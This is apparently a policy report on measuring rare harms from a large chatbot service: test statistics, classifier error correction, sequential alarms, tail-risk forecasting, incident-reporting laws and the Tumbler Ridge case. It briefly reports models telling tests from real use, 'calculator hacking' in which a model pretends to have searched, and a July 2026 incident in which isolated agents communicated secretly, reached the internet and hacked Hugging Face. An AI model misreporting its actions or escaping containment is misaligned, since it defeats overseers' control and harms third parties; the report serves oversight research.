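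The 3 comes from asking how lucky a bad model would have to be. If the true failure rate is *p*, the chance that all *n* tests come out clean is (1 − *p*)^*n*. This chance falls to 5 percent when:

(1 − *p*)^*n* = 0.05, which gives *p* ≈ 3/*n*

If an evaluator runs 10,000 tests and sees no failures, they can be 95 percent confident that the failure rate is below about 3 in 10,000, because at any higher rate they would have seen at least one failure more than 95 percent of the time. To show with the same confidence that the rate is below 1 in 100,000, the evaluator needs 300,000 tests without a failure. For 1 in 10 million, they need 30 million. The same calculation applies to subgroups. If only 200 of the 10,000 tests were in Thai, the failure rate for Thai speakers could be as high as 1.5 percent.

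All this assumes that the evaluator would recognize a failure. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* advises readers of a drug trial that reports "no serious adverse effects" to ask how thoroughly the researchers looked for them, how many patients they studied, and for how long. AI evaluators often use another model to check for failures. *Catching One in Five* (2026) found that one such judge, used on AI agents that handle customers' transactions, caught only about a fifth of the known kinds of defect. If the judge of the 10,000 tests caught a fifth of failures, the upper limit would rise from 3 in 10,000 to 15 in 10,000, or 750,000 failures a day. If nobody knows what share of failures the judge misses, a test that finds none can't set an upper limit on the failure rate.

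The tests also have to resemble real use, and most don't. Evaluators deliberately choose hard or strange questions, and models can often tell that they are being tested. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026) had OpenAI's GPT-5.2 classify transcripts as tests or real conversations. The model correctly identified at least 98.9 percent of the traditional tests and mistook about 5 percent of real conversations for tests.

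The same team, at OpenAI, tried to close the gap by replaying real conversations. They took users' conversations with an earlier model, cut each one off after a user's message, and had the new model write the next reply. An automated grader counted instances of 20 kinds of misbehavior in the replies. After the release, the team ran the same grader on real traffic to see how well the replays had forecast misbehavior. The work covered about 1.3 million conversations from four releases.

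Most forecasts were within a factor of two to five of the real rate. When a kind of misbehavior became at least 1.5 times more or less common, the forecast got the direction right 84 percent of the time. But for GPT-5.4, the method was no better overall than assuming that nothing would change. The method also badly underestimated "calculator hacking", in which the model uses its web browser as a calculator while acting as if it had searched for something. The forecast was 1.7 cases per 100,000 conversations, and the real rate was 35.2. Williams and colleagues attribute this error mainly to differences between the simulated environment and the live one, some of which they have since fixed.

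For fairly common misbehavior, a licensing authority would learn more from such a forecast than from a clean set of invented tests, and it could check the forecast after release. An outside evaluator without access to a company's logs could replay the public WildChat conversations instead, although in this study doing so raised the average error from a factor of 1.75 to 2.44.

### Why most flags are false

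After release, classifiers score every conversation. Harmless conversations outnumber harmful ones by about 100,000 to 1, so even an excellent classifier flags far more harmless conversations than harmful ones. If a classifier caught 95 percent of the harmful conversations and wrongly flagged only 0.1 percent of the harmless ones, more than 99 percent of its flags would still be wrong.

A second check greatly raises the share of flags that are true. Suppose another classifier reviews every flag, keeps 90 percent of the true ones and only 1 percent of the false ones, and makes its mistakes independently of the first.

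| Stage, for one day | Harmful conversations | Harmless conversations | Share that is harmful |
|---|---|---|---|
| All conversations | 5,000 | 499,995,000 | 0.001% |
| After one classifier | 4,750 | about 500,000 | 0.9% |
| After a second, independent check | 4,275 | about 5,000 | 46% |

At two minutes each, reviewing all 505,000 original flags would take about 2,100 people a full shift every day, while reviewing the 9,275 that remain after the second check would take about 39. However, 725 harmful conversations would go unreviewed because one classifier or the other misses them. The developer would also be unwise to close accounts automatically after a single flag, since nearly all the people it punished would be innocent.

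The 46 percent figure assumes that the classifiers make errors independently, which is doubtful. Classifiers from the same company often learn from similar examples and apply the same written policy, so they are likely to make the same mistakes. *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling* (Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that has run daily at the image-sharing site Pinterest for more than a year. Experts who reviewed its false positives found mostly borderline material and rarely anything plainly harmless. Such cases would be hard for a second classifier too. For the AI service, they might include a thriller writer's hacking scene or a student's homework on network security.

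If the second check let through 20 percent of the false flags instead of 1 percent, 100,000 false flags would remain, and only about 4 percent of all remaining flags would be real. A developer should therefore measure the second check's error rate on conversations that the first has already flagged. It could also give the second check different evidence, such as the account's history or proof that the user owns the network in question.

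### Correcting a measured rate for the classifier's mistakes

The developer's report to the authority needs to give the rate of harm, and the rate of flags is a poor substitute. In the example, the classifier flags about 101 of every 100,000 conversations, but only 1 of those 100,000 is harmful.

Statisticians have had a correction for this since 1978, the Rogan-Gladen estimator. It uses the classifier's sensitivity, the share of harmful conversations that it catches, and its specificity, the share of harmless ones that it correctly leaves alone. Flags come from both groups:

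flagged rate = sensitivity × true rate + (1 − specificity) × (1 − true rate)

*Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) solves this for the true rate:

true rate = (flagged rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

The formula gives the correct rate of 0.001 percent, or 1 in 100,000, when the flagged rate is 0.10095 percent, the specificity is 99.9 percent and the sensitivity is 95 percent.

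Suppose the developer overestimates the specificity by 0.01 percentage points, believing it to be 99.91 percent. The formula then gives about 11.5 harmful conversations in 100,000, more than eleven times the true rate. If the developer underestimates the specificity by the same amount, the formula gives about minus 9.5 in 100,000, which is impossible. Either error is too small to appear in most test reports, but it shifts the estimate by about ten times the true rate.

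Having people check more conversations would not make the formula usable. To know the specificity to within 0.01 percentage points, the developer would need human judgments on about 380,000 harmless conversations. Estimating the true rate to within half its value would take about 150 million. *Counting the Uncounted* (2026), which used AI to search police crash reports for harm to pregnant women, had the same problem even though the harm was much more common, at about one case in a thousand. It concluded that the corrected count was meaningless unless specificity was nearly perfect.

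The solution, which *Counting the Uncounted* also used, is to make the correction only among records that a first search has picked out, where true cases are much more common. In the AI example, people could review a random 10,000 of the day's 505,000 flags. They should find about 94 real cases, enough to estimate the number of real cases among all the flags to within about 20 percent. The developer would then divide that estimate by the classifier's sensitivity to account for the cases it missed.

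The sensitivity is hard to measure on real traffic. The classifier in the example misses 250 harmful conversations a day, about one in every two million that it doesn't flag, so a random check of unflagged conversations would almost never find one. The check is still worth doing, because the classifier may be much worse than its maker thinks. *How User-AI Mistreatment Occurs and Matters in Conversational Systems?* (2026) reports that a human check of 29 unflagged messages from a public collection of chats found four missed cases.

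Error rates also change. According to *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026), reusing a judge's measured error rates for a new model requires assuming that the judge makes the same mistakes on the new model's replies. If an update makes the model chattier and the classifier's specificity falls by 0.01 percentage points, the corrected rate could rise tenfold with no change in actual harm. The developer should therefore measure the errors again after each significant update. Pinterest normally reports its uncorrected rate and switches to the correction when false positives exceed about a tenth of the measured rate, compared with 99 percent in the AI example.

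### Detecting a doubling

Suppose the developer draws a random sample of one million conversations each week. A classifier screens them, and people check everything it flags, including about 1,000 false flags a week, which is roughly one person's job. For simplicity, assume this process finds every harmful conversation. The sample should then yield about 10 cases in a normal week and about 20 if the true rate doubles.

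The human check is essential because the number of flags alone would not reliably show that the harm had doubled. The weekly count would rise only from about 1,010 to 1,019, and chance routinely moves it by 30 in either direction.

Even with perfect checking, a normal week will rarely have exactly 10 cases. The developer might set an alarm at 16, a count that would be reached in about 84 percent of weeks if the rate had doubled. It would also be reached in about 5 percent of weeks if nothing had changed, or about 2.5 false alarms a year. A plan with 20 such indicators would produce about 50 a year, and staff would soon stop taking them seriously. A larger sample would make a real increase much easier to distinguish from chance.

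| Weekly sample | Expected cases, normal and doubled | Alarm at | Chance of catching a doubling in its first week | False alarms a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 1 and 2 | 4 | 14% | 1 |
| 1 million | 10 and 20 | 16 | 84% | 2.5 |
| 10 million | 100 and 200 | 150 | over 99% | almost none |

A sample of 10 million would need about ten reviewers, which a company of this size could easily afford. Smaller increases remain hard to detect. With the one-million sample, a 20 percent rise in harm would set off the alarm in only about 16 percent of weeks.

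Pinterest samples items more often when a classifier rates them as suspicious, then gives each of those items less weight in the total. If a certain kind of conversation is 100 times as likely to enter the sample, each one counts for a hundredth as much. This finds more cases in a sample of the same size without inflating the estimated rate. It works less well for a new kind of harm that the classifier doesn't rate as suspicious. Such cases would seldom enter the sample, and when one did, its heavy weight would make the estimate jump.

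These calculations treat each case as a separate event. At the normal rate, the service has 35,000 harmful conversations a week, and a doubling might come from 35,000 more people or from a single network of automated accounts. The sample count would be about the same in either case, but the remedies would be very different, so the developer should also count the accounts involved. Counting messages creates a related problem, because several bad messages may come from one conversation. *How User-AI Mistreatment Occurs and Matters in Conversational Systems?* acknowledges that its margins of error were too narrow for this reason.

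### Borrowing from vaccine safety

Officials monitoring new vaccines face the same problem with repeated checks. If they look for extra seizures every week and accept a 5 percent chance of error each time, they will almost certainly raise a false alarm within a year or so. The Vaccine Safety Datalink, a US program that uses electronic health records, pioneered the use of sequential tests for this purpose, which limit the chance of a false alarm over the whole monitoring period.

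The original version, by the statistician Abraham Wald, requires the analyst to name a specific increase to look for, such as a doubling, as *Signal Detection and Monitoring Based on Longitudinal Healthcare Data* explains. The version now common in vaccine safety, MaxSPRT, estimates the increase from the data. Each week the analyst compares *c*, the number of cases so far, with *μ*, the number expected at the normal rate. If *c* is larger, the strength of the evidence is:

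evidence = *c* × ln(*c*/*μ*) − (*c* − *μ*)

The alarm sounds when this exceeds a threshold. Analysts calculate the threshold before they start, from how many times they plan to check the data, how many cases they expect and the overall chance of a false alarm they will accept, according to *Adjusting for both sequential testing and systematic error in safety surveillance*.

For 52 weekly checks with 10 expected cases each, a threshold of about 4 keeps the chance of any false alarm during the year below 5 percent. One week with 20 cases gives a score of 3.9, just below the threshold. A second such week brings the total to 40 cases against 20 expected, and the score to 7.7. If the rate doubles at the outset, the test detects it about 44 percent of the time in the first week and about 85 percent by the end of the second. The developer detects the increase about a week later than with the simple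 alarm at 16, but each indicator produces at most about one false alarm in 20 years instead of 50.

MaxSPRT suits a new vaccine because any extra risk is there from the first dose. An AI model may be safe for months and then get worse after an update. If the rate of harm doubled after 30 normal weeks, the earlier data would dilute the increase, and the test would typically take about six weeks to detect it. The developer could restart the count at each major update, but every restart adds another chance of a false alarm. Statisticians handle this with "alpha spending", deciding in advance how to divide the total allowance for false alarms among the checks of the data. A developer that expects six major updates in a year could give each new count a sixth of the year's allowance.

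*Robust Alpha Spending for Unstable Data* points out that these tests also normally assume the data behind earlier looks won't change. Health records do change, and so will AI records. When Pinterest finds that its labels were biased, it corrects the data for the affected days. An AI developer should do the same, but it would then have to recalculate its alarm as well.

A change in how well people look for harm can distort measured rates more than any of the problems above. When the Vaccine Safety Datalink tested its new system on an old whooping cough vaccine known to cause seizures, the vaccine appeared safer than its gentler replacement. *Vaccine Safety Surveillance Systems* reports that recorded seizure rates had changed substantially over time, most likely because data collection had improved. A better AI classifier could similarly make harm appear to increase by finding cases that the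 old one missed.

An alarm should therefore prompt a quick check of the measurement. Pinterest relabels the same sample and sends experts the items that most influenced the result before it accepts a rise as real. A developer could finish both steps well within the 24 hours that the worked plan allows for a first response to cyberattacks.

### OpenAI's estimates of users in crisis

The worked plan's figure for the share of users in crisis comes from OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (October 2025). This is the most widely quoted measurement of rare events on a chatbot, and it also covers emotional reliance. The Decoder's *OpenAI tightens ChatGPT safeguards for mental health conversations* converts the percentages into numbers of people, based on 800 million weekly users.

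| Possible sign of | Share of weekly users | People a week | Share of messages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 560,000 | 0.01% |
| Suicidal planning or intent | 0.15% | 1.2 million | 0.05%, including implicit signs and suicidal thoughts |
| Emotional reliance on the chatbot | 0.15% | 1.2 million | 0.03% |

The three groups overlap, so their numbers can't be added together. To get the estimates, OpenAI wrote detailed guides to what each kind of distress looks like in a conversation, had outside clinicians review its definitions, and searched real traffic for matches. It called the results an initial analysis and warned that small differences in method could change them significantly. In a footnote, OpenAI says it had to accept some false positives to catch a useful share of the real cases. It compares this to testing for a disease that affects one person in 10,000, where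 even a very accurate test may flag more healthy people than sick ones.

OpenAI did not publish its search's error rates with its estimates, so outsiders cannot correct them. If the search wrongly flagged 0.05 percent of users, the true figure for suicidal planning would be about 0.10 percent, or 400,000 fewer people a week than OpenAI estimated. If it flagged nobody wrongly but missed a third of the real cases, the true figure would be about 1.8 million people a week.

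Counting users instead of messages also magnifies classifier errors. Suppose a classifier wrongly flags one message in 10,000, and a typical user sends 50 messages a week. About 0.5 percent of users would get at least one false flag each week, more than three times the 0.15 percent that OpenAI reported. OpenAI presumably guarded against this, but the published description doesn't explain how.

Most of the public criticism concerned scale. Jason Nagata, who studies young adults' technology use at the University of California, San Francisco, rightly said in Health Tech World's *ChatGPT discloses data on users exhibiting suicidal ideation or psychosis symptoms* that 0.07 percent of hundreds of millions of users "can be quite a few people".

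OpenAI's new model gave acceptable replies in 91 percent of a set of suicide and self-harm tests. OpenAI had chosen the test conversations because they were likely to produce bad replies, and it said the error rates did not represent ordinary traffic. ABC7 News' *Over 1 million people talk to ChatGPT about suicide weekly* misreported the result as an admission that ChatGPT failed to direct people to help 9 percent of the time.

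The company could have prevented the confusion by publishing the ordinary failure rate. It estimated that an update had cut replies that fell short of its standards by 65 percent in real traffic about suicide and self-harm, but it did not give the starting rate. The rate could have fallen from 10 percent to 3.5 percent or from 1 percent to 0.35 percent, and a regulator would regard those cases very differently.

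There were also no earlier figures to compare with October's. Khaleej Times' *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* reports that before the problem became public, OpenAI's investigators looked for fraud, foreign influence operations and child exploitation material, but did not search conversations for psychological distress. So the October figures can't show whether the flattering GPT-4o update that April increased the number of users in crisis.

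OpenAI's *An update on our mental health-related work* (2026), from February, raised the number of weekly users to more than 900 million but gave no new rates. If the October rates still applied, about 1.35 million people a week would show signs of suicidal planning in their conversations. *A pragmatic classification framework for AI incident monitoring* (2026) used the October estimates to calculate how many such conversations Americans have each month, assuming that people use other companies' chatbots in the same way. Estimating the problem across the industry therefore depends on one company's rough first estimate, which is a good argument for making the measurement a license condition.

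### Forecasting failures that testing did not find

The rule of three uses only the number of clean tests and ignores how close each one came to failing. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025), written mostly by researchers at Anthropic, describes a way to use that information. A language model picks its words partly at random, so the same request may get a refusal 9,999 times and a dangerous answer once. The chance of a bad answer to a particular request is called its elicitation probability. In a large service, most of the danger comes from the few requests with the highest elicitation probabilities.

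Researchers noticed that as the number of requests grows, the chance that the worst one produces a dangerous answer rises in a regular way. In a made-up example, the worst of 100 requests has a one-in-a-million chance of producing a dangerous answer, and the worst of 1,000 has a 1 in 10,000 chance. The natural logarithm of the probability has shrunk in magnitude by a third, from −13.8 to −9.2. If it shrinks by a third with every further tenfold increase, the worst of 10,000 requests will have a chance of about 1 in 460, and the worst of 100,000 about 1 in 60. An evaluator could then predict dangerous answers in a large service without having seen one.

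The method converts each probability *p* into a score, −log(−log *p*), and fits a straight line relating the ten highest scores to the logarithm of the share of requests that exceed each one. The evaluator then extends the line to the size of the real service. The idea comes from extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that engineers use to estimate a hundred-year flood from a few decades of river records.

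To test the method, the team had a version of Claude write 100,000 requests for instructions on each of 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. They used samples of 100 to 1,000 requests to forecast the worst result among up to 90,000, mostly by measuring the probability that a model would produce one specific harmful sentence. Overall, 72 percent of forecasts were within a factor of ten of the truth. When they forecast 90,000 requests from 900, 86 percent were that close. The method underestimated the danger in 34 percent of cases, compared with 72 percent for a simpler statistical method.

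A factor of ten is generous, since a forecast of 1 in 1,000 would count as a success even if the truth were 1 in 100. The largest test also stopped at 500,000 requests, about a thousandth of the imaginary service's daily traffic. A more serious limit, which Jones and colleagues acknowledge, is that their test and "deployment" requests came from the same source, whereas real attackers change their requests when the old ones stop working.

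*Training Agents to Fail Predictably* (Schwarzer and Niekum, 2026) shows how much that assumption matters. Schwarzer and Niekum applied the same forecast to real prompts marked as toxic in WildChat, and measured the probability that a model would begin its reply with an offensive word. The forecast was too low for all eleven models.

Schwarzer and Niekum's explanation is that a small sample may contain no examples of a rare but dangerous kind of request. In one experiment, a model had to keep a password secret, and 0.32 percent of the prompts were specially optimized attacks. A sample of 44 prompts had about an 87 percent chance of including none of them, while a set of 891 almost always included at least one. The line fitted to the small sample described ordinary attempts quite well but gave no information about the optimized ones. They propose training the model so that its worst failures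 follow the line. This reduced the squared forecasting error by factors of 14 and about 60 in their two main experiments, but all the models they trained were far from the frontier.

Another approach is to make failures happen more often and then correct the estimate for this. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) does this by steering a model into unsafe behavior, collecting the harmful answers, and working out how likely the normal model is to give them. This needs far fewer samples than repeatedly asking the normal model. The method estimates the risk for a given request, so the developer still has to know which requests people will send.

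Forecasts could be more useful after release, when the developer has real requests to work from. Jones and colleagues suggest tracking the highest elicitation probability in live traffic as a measure of how close the model is to a serious failure. A monitoring plan could use this measure for harms that should never happen even once, where the only other evidence would be a weekly count of zero.

### Why counting fails for a single catastrophe

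Suppose the imaginary service handles about 180 billion conversations in a year, no catastrophe follows, and nobody could have overlooked one. By the rule of three, the true rate is probably below 3 in 180 billion conversations, so a year without a catastrophe is still compatible with a rate of as many as three a year. Ten such years would lower the limit to three in ten years, but few models will stay in use that long.

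Replaying conversations before release doesn't reliably catch rare harms either. Williams and colleagues point out that a disaster that happens once in 10 million conversations probably won't appear in a simulation of one million.

Common harms can sometimes warn of rare ones. A break-in at a shop and a break-in at a power company may begin with similar requests to a model, so a rise in shop break-ins is a reason to worry about power companies too. Other catastrophes have no such link to common harms. A model could flatter its users less every month while getting better at designing viruses, and the weekly mental health figures would not show the growing danger. Each major update can also add abilities, which makes the old model's record a poor guide to the new one.

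An average over ordinary users also doesn't describe a determined attacker, who looks for the worst request and keeps trying. If a request has a 1 in 1,000 chance of producing a dangerous answer, someone who sends it 1,000 times has a 63 percent chance of getting at least one.

In the worked plan, the expected damage from assisted break-ins was $73 million a year. A 1 percent chance each year of an attack that costs $10 billion would add $100 million a year to the expected damage, but in 99 years out of 100 no such attack would appear in the figures. Even if a developer reduced its weekly count of ordinary break-ins to zero, it would remove less than half of the total expected damage.

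Aircraft makers can't observe one-in-a-billion failures, so they calculate the probability from the failure rates of separate parts. Nobody knows how to divide a language model into such parts, so for catastrophic risks a licensing authority has to rely mainly on tests of what the model can do when experts use it and on determined attempts to break its safeguards. It would also need to know about near misses, including those the company doesn't see.

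## Finding harm outside the conversation and reporting it

A developer's logs stop when the user closes the conversation, and most serious harm happens after that. Suppose someone gets working attack code from a chatbot, and three weeks later ransomware locks a hospital's computers. The developer has a record of the code but doesn't know about the attack, and the hospital has no reason to suspect a chatbot was involved. If the developer deletes ordinary conversations after 30 days and no classifier flagged this one, investigators have nine days to connect the attack to the conversation before the record is gone.

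Often the victim never used the model. A retired teacher who loses her savings to a convincing email from a fake bank has no conversations for anyone to review. Suicides are also hard to detect, because when a user dies the account goes quiet, and the logs look the same as if the user had lost interest.

### Where the evidence turns up

The safety chapter of the EU code, *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025), requires developers that sign it to look for harm outside their own logs. They must tell users and deployers about any direct channels for reporting harm, and review police and media reports, social media posts, research papers and incident databases, though each of these sources misses some harms.

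| Source | What it can reveal | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Complaints from users and relatives | Harm that someone noticed, often within days | People who don't know they were harmed or don't connect it with the model |
| Deployers | Whether money moved or a patient got the wrong dose | The same failure at other businesses, and anything they hide to protect their reputation |
| Doctors | Overdoses, injuries and psychiatric crises, with the patient's history | Chatbot use, unless they ask about it |
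| Police | Crimes, and the contents of suspects' phones and computers | Crimes that victims don't report |
| Cybersecurity firms | Attack code and methods seen at many customers | Victims who can't afford them, and often which model wrote the code |
| Courts | Internal company documents and sworn testimony | Cases that settle early, and anything recent |
| Researchers | Patterns across many people, and flaws they provoke on purpose | How often a flaw does damage in ordinary use |
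| Whistleblowers | Problems that managers knew about and kept quiet | Harm that nobody inside the company has noticed |
| Public incident databases | Cases from many companies in one place | Cases that never reached the press, and the number of people who used the model safely |

Some of this evidence would be easy to collect. Emergency doctors already ask patients about alcohol and medication. They could also record whether a patient in a mental health crisis had been using a chatbot, which one and for how long. Researchers could then count these cases, but they would have to interpret them cautiously, because asking about one possible cause encourages people to blame it.

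Cybersecurity firms could send each developer a sample of the code used in an attack, and the developer could search its logs for similar code. Exact matches would be rare because attackers edit the code a model gives them, so the search would have to allow for changes. It would fail if the attacker had run an open-weight model on their own computer.

According to act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*, the European Commission wants companies to track relevant information continuously, because traces of what led to an incident are easily lost or overwritten before the company hears of it. Repairs can also destroy evidence, and the law firm Freshfields points to a rule in the EU AI Act that bars companies from altering a system during an investigation in ways that could spoil later study of the causes, unless they tell the authorities first. That could delay an urgent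 fix. The developer of a hosted model can avoid most of the problem by saving copies of the model, its instructions, its filters and the relevant conversations before changing anything.

### Screening a pile of complaints

A regulator that pooled complaints about every licensed model could screen them with a tool from drug safety, the proportional reporting ratio. It compares the share of one product's reports that concern a particular harm with the share for all other products. Suppose the regulator has 1,000 reports about model A, 30 of which concern self-harm, and 10,000 reports about other models, 100 of which do:

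proportional reporting ratio = (30 / 1,000) ÷ (100 / 10,000) = 3% ÷ 1% = 3

Self-harm makes up three times as large a share of the complaints about model A. Chance alone is unlikely to explain this, since the 95 percent confidence interval for the ratio runs from about 2.0 to 4.5. Drug regulators have commonly treated a ratio of 2 or more, with at least three cases and a statistical test, as reason to investigate further, and these numbers easily meet that standard.

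A ratio of 3 doesn't prove that model A is more dangerous. The ratio compares self-harm reports with other reports, but the regulator needs to know how often users are harmed. If model A has 300 million users, the other models together have a billion, and both groups produce one self-harm report for every 10 million users, the ratio could still be 3 because model A's users complain less about everything else.

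Complaints about other subjects can move the ratio in either direction. If half of the 1,000 reports were about a login fault, fixing it before anyone complained would have left self-harm with 30 of 500 reports and a ratio of 6. If a price increase brought in 2,000 extra complaints, self-harm would make up 30 of 3,000 reports and there would be no warning. A regulator can reduce this problem by comparing only reports about safety.

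Publicity also distorts the count. After a widely reported lawsuit, relatives of other users may recognize what happened to those users and report events from a year earlier. Several people may also report the same death. If ten of the 30 reports describe one person, removing the nine duplicates lowers the ratio to about 2.1. So the investigators next need to read the 30 reports, match them to conversations where the law allows, and find out how many people used each model.

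### Testing whether the model caused the harm

Timing is the easiest test of whether a chatbot caused harm, but it mostly helps rule the chatbot out. If a user stopped sleeping and began hearing voices in March and first opened the chatbot in May, the chatbot didn't start the illness, though it may have made it worse. Doctors who study side effects also check whether a symptom fades when the patient stops a drug and returns when they start again. Investigators could look for the same pattern in people who take breaks from a chatbot, but some people take a break because they already feel better.

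Comparing users with non-users is even less reliable, because people already in distress may be more likely to turn to a chatbot. A fairer comparison is between users of model A and users of model B of similar age, medical history and amount of use, but the two groups may still differ in ways nobody recorded.

Staggered releases offer much better evidence, and developers already use them. Suppose the imaginary service gives an update to 10 million randomly chosen users four weeks before everyone else, and compares them with another random 10 million who are still waiting. Because the users were chosen at random, the groups should otherwise be alike. If 12 people in 100,000 normally go to an emergency room for self-harm in four weeks, each group should have about 1,200 visits. An update that raised the rate by 10 percent would produce 1,320 in the first group. Chance typically creates a gap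 of about 50, so a gap of 120 would stand out. With only a million people in each group, there would be 132 visits against 120, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

The developer has a list of who got the update and hospitals have records of who came in, but neither should give this information to the other. A national statistics office could receive both lists with codes in place of names, match them, and publish only the two totals. The US vaccine program that uses electronic health records has an easier task because the same health organizations usually know who was vaccinated and who fell ill.

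Many countries would require users' consent for this kind of matching. If 5 percent agreed, each group would shrink to 500,000, and a 10 percent increase would mean 66 visits in one group and 60 in the other. That difference would be too small to detect, although a doubling would still be obvious. The volunteers would probably differ from other users, but the comparison between the two groups would still be fair as long as they agreed before the update.

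Staggered releases are less useful for detecting a model's effect on crime. A hacker with several accounts can use whichever has the new version, and the victims are elsewhere. Police records could show that computer break-ins rose after a release, but a new flaw in popular office software might explain the rise just as well. Investigators usually have to work case by case, comparing the attack code with the developer's logs or finding the conversation with the model on a suspect's computer.

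Even a very good study couldn't identify which 120 of the 1,320 people would have stayed out of the hospital without the update. A regulator can act on the total, but a court deciding whether a chatbot caused one person's death needs evidence about that person.

### Who must report, and how fast

The legal texts set quite different reporting deadlines. The three state texts are the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), the New York State Senate's *S. 8828*, which rewrote the RAISE Act, and the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*. PYMNTS's *House Bill Would Require Frontier AI Developers to Report Dangerous Activity* (2026) summarizes the AI Incident Reporting Act, which Representative Nathaniel Moran introduced in Congress in June. The SAFE AI Act, the House discussion draft, would also require incident reports.

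| Rule | Who reports | To whom | Deadline |
|---|---|---|---|
| California, in force | Developers of frontier models | Office of Emergency Services | 15 days after discovering the incident |
| New York, from January 2027 | Developers of frontier models | A new office in the Department of Financial Services | 72 hours after determining that an incident occurred or having reason to believe it |
| Illinois, from January 2027 | Developers of frontier models | State emergency management agency and attorney general | 72 hours after having reason to believe that an incident occurred |
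| EU Code of Practice, voluntary | Signatories whose models pose systemic risk | EU AI Office and, where applicable, national authorities | 2 days for serious, irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, 5 for a serious cybersecurity breach, 10 for a death, 15 for other serious harm |
| AI Incident Reporting Act, proposed | Developers of models that the Commerce Department selects | Secretary of Commerce, who must tell congressional leaders of the most serious cases within 48 hours | 7 days after discovery |

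All three states also require the developer to tell a suitable authority, such as the police, within 24 hours if an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury. Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026) gives the maximum penalty as $1 million in California and, in the other two states, $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones.

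The event that starts a reporting deadline matters as much as the deadline's length. California's deadline runs from "discovering" an incident, which may let a slow investigation postpone it, as aviation's rule does. New York and Illinois mostly prevent this by starting the deadline when the developer knows enough to reasonably believe an incident has occurred. The EU code goes a little further on causation. A signatory that reasonably suspects its model led to a death must report within 10 days of learning that the model was involved, even if it hasn't proved that the model caused the death.

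California requires much less detail in incident reports than the EU code does. It asks for the date, the reasons the incident qualifies, "a short and plain statement" of what happened, and whether the incident involved internal use. Under the EU code, the first report must also cover the harm, the chain of events, the model's part in it and the developer's response. The developer then sends updates at least every four weeks until the incident is resolved, and a final report with a root cause analysis within 60 days after resolving it. *Trust but Verify* (2026), a Carnegie Endowment report on carrying out the California law, concluded that the state still needs to ensure it gets enough information about serious incidents.

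None of the state laws requires a deployer to report an incident, so a bank whose assistant helped a thief could leave the reporting to the developer, which may not know about the incident. Anyone can send a report to the state, but the agencies only have to review reports from developers. A license could fix this by requiring deployers to report to the developer and the authority at the same time.

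### What counts as an incident

The three state laws define a "critical safety incident" in the same four ways:

- someone steals, alters or gains unauthorized access to a model's weights, and this results in death or injury
- a catastrophic risk comes true, with the usual single-incident minimum of more than 50 casualties or $1 billion in damage
- the developer loses control of a model, and this causes death or injury
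- a model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, outside a test meant to provoke this, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk

Only the last category doesn't require injury or loss. The EU's threshold is much lower. Its legal definition, reproduced on artificialintelligenceact.eu, covers events where an AI system "directly or indirectly" leads to serious harm, and the code's deadlines apply to a single death or one person's serious mental or physical injury.

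*New York Could Share Frontier AI Safety Reports Nationwide Without New Legislation* (Narayan, 2026) describes a July 2026 incident in which OpenAI was testing the hacking ability of AI agents, most of them running on an unreleased research model. The agents were supposed to stay isolated, but they found a way to communicate, reached the internet and hacked into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. No deaths or injuries were reported, and the damage was presumably far below $1 billion, so California's law would require a report only if the agents had deceived OpenAI. Lawyers could argue at length about whether the agents' secret messages counted as deception. Under the EU code, the same incident looks like a serious cybersecurity breach, which must be reported within five days.

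Reporting rules almost everywhere cover near misses poorly. The EU code defines a near miss as a situation in which a serious incident could have happened but didn't, but it requires developers to report data on near misses only when they seem connected to an incident that did happen. LawAI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* notes that California does not require companies to tell the Office of Emergency Services about a specific and substantial danger that has not yet caused an incident. Moran's bill might cover near misses better, because it applies to dangerous capabilities as well as incidents, but the Commerce Department would set the reporting thresholds after consulting developers and other experts.

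A license should require the developer to report near misses, but not to write a full report on each. At the release level in the worked plan, the model helps with about 3,650 attacks a year, of which about 3,600 fail, and thousands of separate reports would overwhelm the regulator. The developer could instead send a monthly count of near misses and write individual reports only when a safeguard failed and the intended target was something like a hospital or a power company.

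### What OpenAI knew before Tumbler Ridge

On February 10, 2026, an 18-year-old shot and killed eight people in Tumbler Ridge, a remote town in British Columbia, and then killed herself. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Flagged Canada Suspect Eight Months Before Mass Shooting* (2026) reports that about 25 other people were injured. OpenAI had banned her ChatGPT account in June 2025.

The Associated Press's *Canada school shooter's ChatGPT account flagged months ago* (2026) reported that, according to OpenAI, the company's abuse detection had identified the shooter's account for "furtherance of violent activities". OpenAI said it considered referring the account to the Royal Canadian Mounted Police (RCMP) but decided that the activity didn't meet its threshold. CIPPIC, a Canadian technology law clinic, adds that automated systems had flagged conversations describing scenarios of gun violence.

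*Before Tumbler Ridge, Reporting Suggests OpenAI Made a Choice*, by the law firm Edelson, relays a Wall Street Journal report that about a dozen OpenAI employees reviewed the activity, that some of them wanted to contact the police, and that the company's leaders decided against it. Edelson represents plaintiffs, so its account is hardly neutral, but OpenAI has confirmed that it considered a referral and didn't make one. Its policy at the time required "an imminent and credible risk of serious physical harm to others" for a referral.

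The Tumbler Ridge shooter evaded her ban by opening a second ChatGPT account. OpenAI found it only after the police had named her, according to CFJC Today's *OpenAI says Tumbler Ridge shooter evaded ban with second ChatGPT account* (2026). The company then gave that account to the police as well. The RCMP confirmed that OpenAI had contacted investigators after the shooting (*RCMP confirm police were contacted about Tumbler Ridge shooter's ChatGPT*, 2026).

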